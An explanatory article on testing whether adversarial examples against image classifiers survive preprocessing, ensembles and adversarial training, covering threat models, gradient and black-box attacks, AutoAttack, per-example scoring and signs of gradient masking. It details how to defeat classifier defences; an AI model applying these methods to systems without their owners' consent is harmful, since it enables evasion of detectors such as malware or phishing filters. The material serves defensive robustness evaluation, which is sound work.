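# Testing whether adversarial examples survive preprocessing, ensembles and adversarial training

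## Adversarial examples, threat models and the three defence layers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. The idea is older than today's neural networks. Researchers evaded simple spam filters this way in 2004, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective method for neural networks, which uses the gradient to decide how to alter the input. The gradient shows how a small change to each input value would affect the model's error. Similar attacks have since worked on speech recognition, video,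 text and malware detection.

To counter adversarial examples, defenders commonly transform the input before the model receives it, combine the decisions of several models, or train the model on adversarial examples. A red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, has to find out whether adversarial examples survive each of these defences separately and all three at once. Testing this requires some definitions, because much of the disagreement over which defences work comes from differences in what testers allowed the attacker to do.

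### The perturbation budget

Let x be the original input, y its correct label and f the classifier. In a widely used guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count an altered input x′ as an adversarial example when

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

Here D is a measure of distance between the two inputs, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest distance the attacker is allowed. The definition assumes that a change within the budget never alters what the picture shows. If it did, the new label might be correct.

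Work on images often uses two distances. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. A common ℓ∞ budget is ε = 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. For a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. The same limit applies to every other pixel, and the attacker may change them all at once.

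An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can spread the change across many values or concentrate it in a few. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could shift every value by about 2 steps or a single value by about 127. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and ε.

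What counts as a small change depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues point out that people can often still read the handwritten digits of MNIST, another standard test set, under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. For malware, the size of the change may not matter, because the attacker needs a program that evades the detector and still does its damage.

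### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the budget. Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 420 of those 940. Clean accuracy is 94% and robust accuracy is 52%, since 520 of the 1,000 images have held. The 60 images that the model got wrong from the start count against it in both figures. (The attack's success rate, over the images that the model first got right, is 420 out of 940, or about 45%. It is easy to mix these numbers up when comparing papers.)

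That 52% is an upper bound, because the true figure depends on the worst input within the budget for each image, and nobody can check every possible input. At 8/255, most of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 different settings, so the number of candidate images has roughly 3,780 digits. An attack searches those candidates. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model can be fooled on that image, but if the search finds none, a better attack might still succeed. Random trials are a poor substitute for a search. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

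Evaluations should report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy because defences that improve one often reduce the other. For example, suppose an undefended model is 94% accurate on clean inputs and 0% accurate under attack, while a defended model is 85% and 50% accurate. The defended model makes fewer mistakes only if more than about 15% of all inputs are attacks. Few systems are attacked that often, so the defence has to be justified by showing that mistakes chosen by an attacker do more harm than random ones. This is often true, but it needs to be argued for the system in question.

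### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The budget is one part of a threat model, which is a description of the goal, knowledge and powers of the attacker the defender means to resist. Some attackers want any wrong label (an untargeted attack), while others need a particular one (a targeted attack). Someone hiding malware only wants a malicious file to look benign. The attacker's powers include the budget and what they can change. Most image research lets the attacker set pixel values directly, which is more control than an attacker has when working through a camera.

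A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's parameters and any defences. A black-box attacker sees at most the system's outputs, which may include confidence scores or just the final label. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker who cannot query the target beforehand can make an adversarial example on a surrogate model they control, then try it on the target. NIST uses the term grey-box for everything in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

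A stated threat model makes a claim of robustness testable. Suppose a defender claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, and an attacker succeeds with a small ℓ∞ change outside that limit. Carlini and colleagues consider such an attack informative, but they don't count it as breaking the defence. This rule is fair to defenders, but it means that a defence can be unbroken and still not be very useful.

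The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models differ greatly from what real attackers do. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector that used an ensemble of models. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring images, without computing gradients. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks match real threats badly, but defend their use because a system that fails under these narrow limits will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. That seems right, and it makes norm-bounded tests good at exposing weak defences but much less good at certifying strong ones.

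A tester normally assumes white-box access even when outsiders can only query the system. This follows from Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century cryptographic rule of assuming that the enemy knows how the mechanism works. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything will also hold against one who knows less, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

Carlini and colleagues allow defenders to keep some information secret, much as cryptographers keep their keys secret, on two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Randomness drawn afresh for each input qualifies, provided the attacker knows the distribution. A fixed random vector added to the model's output fails the second condition, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from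 the observed one. A hidden JPEG quality setting is also a poor secret, because an attacker can try all hundred or so settings. An undisclosed ensemble member is not much better, because replacing it means training another model.

Operational advice conflicts somewhat with this. The US non-profit MITRE, which maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures, recommends that organisations limit what they publish about their models. It also suggests computing features in the cloud to keep preprocessing methods hidden from attackers. Such secrecy may well slow an attacker down, but the robustness figure should not depend on it, because the figure would then drop if the code leaked.

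### The three defence layers

Preprocessing changes the input before it reaches the classifier. The system compresses, blurs, rescales or denoises the picture, or rebuilds it with a generative model, to try to remove the attacker's changes while keeping the picture's content. The classifier itself doesn't have to change, so this layer is comparatively easy to add to an existing system. The July 2026 version of ATLAS lists it as "Predictive AI Input Restoration", and MITRE instructs users to evaluate it against adaptive adversaries who account for the preprocessing.

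An ensemble acts at the point of decision, where several models classify the same input and an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or an average of confidence scores, combines their outputs into one answer. Defenders expect that a change that fools one model will not fool the others, so the defence depends on how much the models differ. Under "Predictive AI Ensembles", MITRE asks for models that differ in architecture, training procedure, features or family, and for an aggregation rule that stops an example that evades one model from controlling the result. MITRE says the models should be "sufficiently diverse" but does not specify how diverse.

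Adversarial training builds the defence into the model's parameters before deployment. During training, the developer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the model and trains it on them with their correct labels. The defence adds no step when the model is in use, but NIST notes that it usually lowers clean accuracy and makes training require much more computation. MITRE lists the method under "Predictive AI Model Hardening", together with robust architectures, certified methods (which come with a mathematical guarantee) and defensive distillation, in which a second model learns from the softened outputs of a first.

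All three layers are in the catalogue, but being listed there is not evidence that a defence works. Defensive distillation is listed too, and NIST records an effective attack on it. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy is more selective, and picks out three classes of defence against adversarial examples that "have proven to be resilient": adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Only adversarial training is one of the three layers here. Formal verification means proving mathematically that no adversarial example exists within a given budget around an input, and it scales badly to large networks. Randomised smoothing returns the label that a model gives most often over many noisy copies of the input. Like preprocessing, it alters the input, but it comes with a proof of robustness for ℓ2 changes, which a blur or a JPEG step lacks. The taxonomy includes ensembles as a mitigation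 for poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data. There is also no settled way to rank the defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* lists a lack of reliable benchmarks among the problems NIST has raised.

A draft successor to that taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Apostol Vassilev, Alina Oprea, Alie Fordyce, Xander Davies and Hamin, 2026), is open for comment until 18 December 2026. It keeps the classification by attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the bulletin announcing it, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems (AI that takes actions through tools) and their mitigations. Neither the abstract nor the bulletin mentions preprocessing, ensembles or adversarial training. The 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

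### Two meanings of "survive"

An adversarial example can survive a defence in two senses, depending on the test. In a static test, the red team checks whether examples it made earlier, without regard to the defence, still work once the defence is in place. For preprocessing, the team passes stored examples through the new compression step. For an ensemble, it shows the whole group examples made on one model. For adversarial training, it replays the old model's examples on the retrained one. In an adaptive test, the red team makes new examples with full knowledge of the defence and aims them at the complete system.

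Results can differ greatly between the two. Suppose a team holds 1,000 stored examples, all of which fool an undefended classifier f. It adds a compression step t, and the defended system f(t(x)) now labels 900 of them correctly. This does not show that the system is 90% robust. An attack that looks for the smallest change that works leaves its examples just across the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance can push them back. The team has learned only that 900 points selected to fool f do not fool f(t(x)). It has not tested the other points within the budget, and an attacker who knows about the compression will search among those.

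A static test is informative when the defence fails it. If the stored examples still work, the defence is useless as it stands, and the team doesn't need a cleverer attack. Carlini and colleagues write: "Defending against non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient." They also reject the usual excuse that the threat model covers only attackers unaware of the defence. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested some defences against such an attacker, solely to show that the defences failed even then. Other researchers later cited the paper in support of this weak threat model, and Carlini and Wagner now say they regret not having made their purpose explicit.

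An adaptive tester works out why a standard attack might fail against a particular defence and redesigns the attack accordingly. Running a well-known attack unchanged is not enough. Its designers tuned it on earlier defences, so it may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness. For instance, the defence may make gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who designed adaptive attacks for particular published defences and circumvented 13 of them.

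## Attack methods and how to score several at once

An adaptive tester still has to choose a standard method to start from, and Carlini and colleagues warn that the best attack on one model may do much worse on another. Methods differ mainly in the information they require from the model. Some use its gradients, others need only its confidence scores, and a few need only the final label.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

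A model's loss L(x, y) measures how badly it does on an input x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. An attacker wants to raise the loss, and the gradient ∇L(x, y) shows which way to move each pixel value to do so. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

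x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the whole budget. If the loss were exactly linear around x, no ℓ∞ attack with the same budget could do better. The loss would rise by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and with 3,072 entries that sum can be large even when each one is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

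FGSM is fast because it needs only one gradient, but it fails when the gradient at x is a poor guide to the loss a full step away. A defence can cause this failure without removing any adversarial examples, an effect called gradient masking, so a paper that reports only FGSM results has tested its defence very little. Carlini and colleagues note that a weak form of adversarial training can cause gradient masking. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out that FGSM's inventors designed it for speed, not to produce the best possible adversarial examples.

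Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y))).

η is the step size and P is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, P clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1. For ℓ2, the attack steps along the gradient itself, and P shortens the whole change if it is longer than ε. With a red value of 120, a budget of 8 and steps of 2, four upward steps reach 128, and the projection cancels a fifth. If the gradient changes sign at 124, PGD reverses direction there, whereas FGSM would already have jumped to 128. Testers often run PGD from several random starting points within the budget, because a single run can get stuck.

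PGD can still fail badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so an evaluation with 1,000 iterations may be hardly stronger than one with 50.

The trouble with cross-entropy takes a little algebra. Write zᵢ for the model's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities pᵢ. The gradient of the loss is then

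(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i.

When the model is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the coefficients are nearly zero and the computer may round them to zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant causes this without changing any of the model's decisions. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence by Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective.

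### Searching for the smallest change

PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ being a valid image.

The condition f(x + δ) ≠ y is awkward to optimise, because a label changes abruptly or not at all. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a smooth penalty. For a chosen wrong class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

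‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · g(x′), where g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′) + κ, 0).

The penalty g falls to zero once the logit of class t exceeds all the others by at least κ. After that, the attack can lower its objective only by making the change smaller. The constant c weights misclassification against distance. If c is too small, the attack stays near the original image, and if it is too large, the attack makes a bigger change than necessary. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a library of attacks and defences, describes a binary search for the smallest c that works. A κ above zero pushes the example further into the wrong class, which is useful in a transfer attack (one prepared on a surrogate model).

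Because the penalty uses logits instead of probabilities, its gradient is less likely to vanish when the model is very confident, though Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could still cause problems. The attack is slow because each value of c requires a new optimisation.

Some later methods do not need c. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) searches within a radius around the original image, shrinking the radius after each success and enlarging it after each failure. The search therefore converges on the boundary between two classes in a single run.

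A minimum-norm attack finds a distance for each image, and the tester can use these distances to calculate robust accuracy at any budget. If the distances for four images are 3/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 14/255, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 8/255 and 25% at 10/255. With PGD, the tester must repeat the attack at each budget or search for the smallest budget that works on each image. However, minimum-norm examples only just succeed, so a randomised defence can easily undo them. Croce and Hein left their minimum-norm attack out of three of their nine tests of randomised defences for this reason, and in the other six it did much worse than their versions of PGD.

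### Attacks that see only the outputs

Both of these approaches depend on gradients, which a defence may hide or distort. If a preprocessing step has no useful gradient, a tester can replace it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass (BPDA). If the defence is random, the tester can average gradients over many draws (EOT). The tester can also use an attack that doesn't need gradients.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduces a random search that needs the model's confidence scores. At each step, the search changes the pixels in a randomly chosen square patch of the image and keeps the change if the loss improves. The patches shrink on a fixed schedule. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that the search uses the full perturbation budget at every step. On ImageNet, when any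 wrong label counted as success, the attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best previous score-based ℓ∞ attack. It even beat some white-box gradient attacks on standard benchmarks, despite having no access to gradients.

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) uses the scores to estimate a gradient. It draws a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, queries the model on either side of the current image, and computes

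[L(x + σv, y) − L(x − σv, y)] / (2σ) · v.

Averaging this over many draws of v approximates the gradient, and each draw takes two queries however many pixels the image has. Because the two queried points are some distance apart, SPSA can detect an overall slope where the exact gradient at x is zero or erratic. Carlini and colleagues report that SPSA has broken many defences but that its settings can be hard to tune.

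Hiding or rounding the confidence scores can stop Square Attack and SPSA, but it doesn't stop Boundary Attack, which needs only the label. Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as a photograph of something else. It then tries small random moves along the decision boundary and towards the original image, rejecting any that would restore the correct label. Carlini and colleagues say the distances it reaches often rival those of the best white-box attacks, but that it needs many more queries. In 2019 they considered more than 100,000 queries not unusual for a black-box attack. NIST's more recent figure of under 1,000 suggests that such attacks now need far fewer, though evading a classifier is easier than finding the smallest change that does so.

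These methods are weakest against randomised defences, because a search that compares one query with the next goes in the wrong direction if the model's output for the same image keeps changing.

### AutoAttack's four components

A tester can't know in advance which of these weaknesses a defence will expose. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which they designed to fix PGD's step-size problem. APGD starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.

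The first component runs APGD for 100 iterations on the cross-entropy loss. The second runs it on a loss that Croce and Hein designed to withstand rescaled logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant with a slightly different denominator and aims it at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.

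The third component, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current point to look for the nearest crossing. Like the second component, it tries nine targets. The fourth component, Square Attack, runs with 5,000 queries and is the only one that uses no gradients.

Testing an image that survives all four attacks takes at least 8,800 passes through the model, counting forward and backward passes separately, and Square Attack accounts for more than half of them. Results for individual defences make that much computation easier to justify. The table gives Croce and Hein's results, in percentages, for the CIFAR-10 defences of Madry et al., Atzmon et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al. under an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

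| Defence | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Chan | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On Madry's model, which uses adversarial training, the three gradient attacks agree closely. Cross-entropy makes Atzmon's model look almost invulnerable, as expected given the vanishing gradient. FAB fails to fool Xiao's model on any image it had classified correctly, while Square Attack reduces the model's accuracy to 20.4%. Using any single attack on all four models would have given a wrong result for at least one of them, although DLR comes closest to being a safe choice. Across all the deterministic defences in the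 study, DLR was always less than 12 points behind the best single attack, while the largest gap was 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that used PGD with 180 restarts. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. It is a good first test, but it uses the same settings for every defence, so it is not an adaptive attack.

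### Scoring by the worst result for each image

The "All four" column is sometimes lower than any single attack's figure, because it counts an image as broken if at least one attack breaks it. To see why this is the right way to count, let s(a, x) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The tester should report

mean over images x of [minimum over attacks a of s(a, x)].

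A common alternative is the result of the strongest single attack:

minimum over attacks a of [mean over images x of s(a, x)].

Per-example scoring takes the minimum result over all attacks for each image, then averages over images. That minimum can't exceed the result of any single attack, so the per-example average can't exceed any attack's average, including the lowest. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, provided every attack stays within the budget. The per-example figure is at least as tight a bound as the lowest single-attack average, and computing it requires no further attacks.

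Suppose a model classifies five images correctly. Attack A breaks images 1 and 2, and attack B breaks images 2, 3 and 4.

| Image | Under A | Under B | Worst of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The strongest single attack leaves 40% accuracy, but an attacker can try both methods on each image and use whichever works. Only image 5 is classified correctly under both attacks, so the accuracy to report is 20%.

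Averaging accuracy over the two attacks would give 50%, but this average is easy to distort. Adding a faulty attack that breaks nothing raises it to about 67%, and adding a copy of A instead raises it to about 53%. The per-example figure stays at 20% in both cases because neither addition breaks image 5.

Two nearly identical attacks count as one. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and PGD differ only in that PGD starts at a random point, so they mostly break the same images. Adding the second to a results table is unlikely to lower the per-example score by much, though it makes the table look more thorough. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different attacks, each carefully tuned to the defence.

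In practice, they say, the strongest attack's average is often very close to the per-example figure. Croce and Hein's results mostly support this, with a gap of about 0.2 points for Madry's model and 1.9 for Xiao's. The rule matters more when a defence causes different attacks to fail on different images. The tester must take the minimum only over attacks with the same norm and budget, since mixing them would measure robustness against an attacker the evaluation did not define. With a randomised defence, taking the worst of many noisy runs would exaggerate the attacker's success, so for each image Croce and Hein chose the attack that did best on average over five runs.

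### DEEPSEC and the trouble with averages

The best-known case of misleading averages is DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences that Ling and colleagues presented in 2019. According to *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), it ran 16 attacks against 13 defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) argued that the results gave little indication of which defences worked.

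Carlini objected partly to DEEPSEC's scoring, which rated defences by their average performance over all attacks. On CIFAR-10 this gave the best score to a defence labelled NAT, though stronger attacks had already shown it to be less accurate than Madry's adversarial training under every distance measure. The averages also mixed ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 attacks (ℓ0 counts how many values change). A score of 60% therefore meant that an attacker would fail 60% of the time if they picked a norm at random and then an attack at random, which Carlini remarks no attacker would do.

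Many of the attacks in the average were also weaker than they should have been. DEEPSEC reported that FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, while Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same model. DEEPSEC reported 82.4% for PGD, where earlier work had found 100%. It also prepared its examples on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones. Like any static test, this measures only whether stored examples transfer.

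The replay also distorted the comparison between attacks. LLC takes a single step towards the class the model assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC takes many such steps. DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC against PGD-based adversarial training, which makes the cruder attack look better. But the platform had replayed only examples that fooled the undefended model, 134 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. LLC therefore succeeded about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

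The DEEPSEC paper concluded that all the defences were more or less effective. Carlini replied that most of them had no robustness against the best attacks then known. He allowed that the results might be of some interest as a study of transfer, which seems fair. A correct scoring rule alone would not have fixed the evaluation, because the worst result over a set of weak, replayed attacks is still weak evidence of robustness.

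### Which attacks are strongest, and at what cost

Since weak attacks can mislead even under the right scoring rule, it helps to know which attacks, and which versions of them, are strong. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, allowing each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They plotted robust accuracy against the budget for every attack, and did the same for an imaginary best attack that takes the smallest successful change found by any method for each image. Their optimality score is

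(ρ₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the best curve),

where ρ₀ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. With 90% clean accuracy and ε₀ = 20, for example, ρ₀ε₀ is 18. An attack with an area of 8 under its curve, compared with 7 for the best curve, scores 10/11, or about 91%.

For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted versions of APGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. FGSM scored 62.9% but ran about 80 times faster than the top-scoring attack. For ℓ2, APGD tied at 92.9% with DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), a minimum-norm attack that took well under half the time. An ℓ∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 62.5% in its worst implementation and was slower than any of the leading attacks. That result may be a little unfair, because Carlini-Wagner implementations commonly default to 10,000 steps, and Cinà and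 colleagues had to reduce this to fit the limit. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which is a further reason to combine several.

Differences between implementations of the same attack may worry a red team more. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox made five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could explore smaller budgets. But for ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, the original version scored 39.1%, while a version in another library that used the DLR loss by default scored 97%. Two teams could therefore both report running APGD on the same model and reach very different conclusions about it.

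*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) also examines which combination of attacks gives the best result for a given amount of computation. The researchers started with seven minimum-norm methods, along with random restarts and targeted versions. A greedy procedure then repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack improved the combined optimality score most per extra pass. Under this rule, an attack that closely resembles another gains little, because the other has already found most of what it would find. Some attacks received only 100 or 200 passes because further passes seldom helped. The researchers built their ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image.

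At AutoAttack's usual ℓ2 budgets, even the 4,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test models. With 12,000 passes, the ensemble lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, and on one ImageNet model the figure fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. For ℓ∞, where most research has concentrated, the largest new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models and was 0.2 points worse on average.

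The compute these attacks need is hard to compare directly. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it breaks it, so it needs fewer passes on weak models, and its average under ℓ∞ ranged from 192 to 6,691 passes per image. The 12,000-pass ensemble always uses more, but it covers every perturbation budget at once. The extra compute is worthwhile if the ranking of defences depends on the budget, and it often does. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. A smaller ensemble can be enough to reject a new defence, because extra passes can only lower a model's measured robustness. If the new defence already does worse after 4,000 passes than an established one does after 12,000, the tester can stop there.

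The new ensembles have a serious gap for testing preprocessing because every attack in them relies on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles do not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain steps without usable ones. AutoAttack partly avoids this problem because it includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients. A tester could add Square Attack to the new ensembles too, since the per-example rule needs only a distance for each image, whichever attack produced it.

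## Telling a strong defence from a failed attack

High robust accuracy, even under a good set of attacks, may mean that few adversarial examples exist within the budget, or only that the attacks missed them. The tester can't tell which from the accuracy alone and needs other evidence.

### How a defence makes gradients useless

Attacks often fail because of gradient masking. Some models learn misleading gradients during training, and some defences are designed in a way that makes masking unavoidable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this second kind obfuscated gradients and describe three forms of it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

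Shattered gradients come from numerical errors or from an operation with no usable derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.31 and 0.33 both round to 0.3, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. A value of 0.36 would round to 0.4 and might change the label, but the attacker can't learn that from a zero gradient.

Stochastic gradients arise when the defence draws fresh randomness for each input, such as by randomly resizing the image. A gradient computed from one draw shows how to fool the model only under that draw. The next draw has a different gradient, so successive attack steps can partly cancel out.

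Vanishing and exploding gradients affect defences that repeatedly apply a computation to its own output, such as a loop that cleans an image many times. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor for each pass. If every factor is 0.8, the product over 500 passes is less than 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. With factors of 1.2, the product overflows instead.

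Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against shattered gradients and EOT against stochastic ones. For defences with long loops, they used a change of variable to restrict the search to images that the loop would leave unchanged. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within each paper's threat model. The six retained 0% to 9% accuracy when tested without added adversarial training. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held.

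A developer can't rule out gradient masking just by avoiding operations that lack a derivative, such as JPEG compression. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe masking in a fully differentiable model.

Attacks can also fail for reasons other than masking. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers that included adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented 13 defences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some had also chosen a loss that didn't track success, so an attack could maximise it perfectly and still not fool the model.

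### Warning signs in the results

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking. In each case, an attack does worse than something it should at least match.

An iterative attack such as PGD should break at least as many images as a one-step attack such as FGSM, because an attacker who may take many small steps can also take a single large one. If FGSM breaks more images than PGD, then PGD has probably stopped at a point where no small step raises the loss, although the loss is higher elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at every iteration for a single image. The loss should mostly rise in a working attack, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

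White-box attackers can also run black-box attacks, so extra knowledge can't make them weaker. If Square Attack does better than PGD, PGD is probably following misleading gradients. Croce and Hein's results for Xiao's defence fit this pattern. An average can hide the problem, so the tester should also check for individual images that only the black-box attack breaks and work out what they have in common.

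Random search doesn't use the model's responses to choose its next draw. An image has thousands of values, so random draws are very unlikely to hit a small region of adversarial examples. If 100,000 random draws find an adversarial example and a gradient attack finds none, the gradient attack is probably missing one that should be easy to find. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying random search on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand draws for each.

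The attacker's success rate should also rise with the budget. Every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so if the success rate falls when the budget doubles, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. A flat success rate is possible but hard to believe of any real classifier, because it would mean that a much larger search space contained almost no new ways to fool the model.

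With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so accuracy should fall to 0%. Even a limited budget can make high accuracy impossible. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey. A model cannot tell these grey images apart, so with ten equally common classes it can get at most 10% of them right. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine-read ballots, reports a clear case of suspiciously high accuracy. An iterative attack with momentum left one network 16% accurate at a budget of 255/255, which allows any change. The researchers attributed this to gradient masking and then refined their attack.

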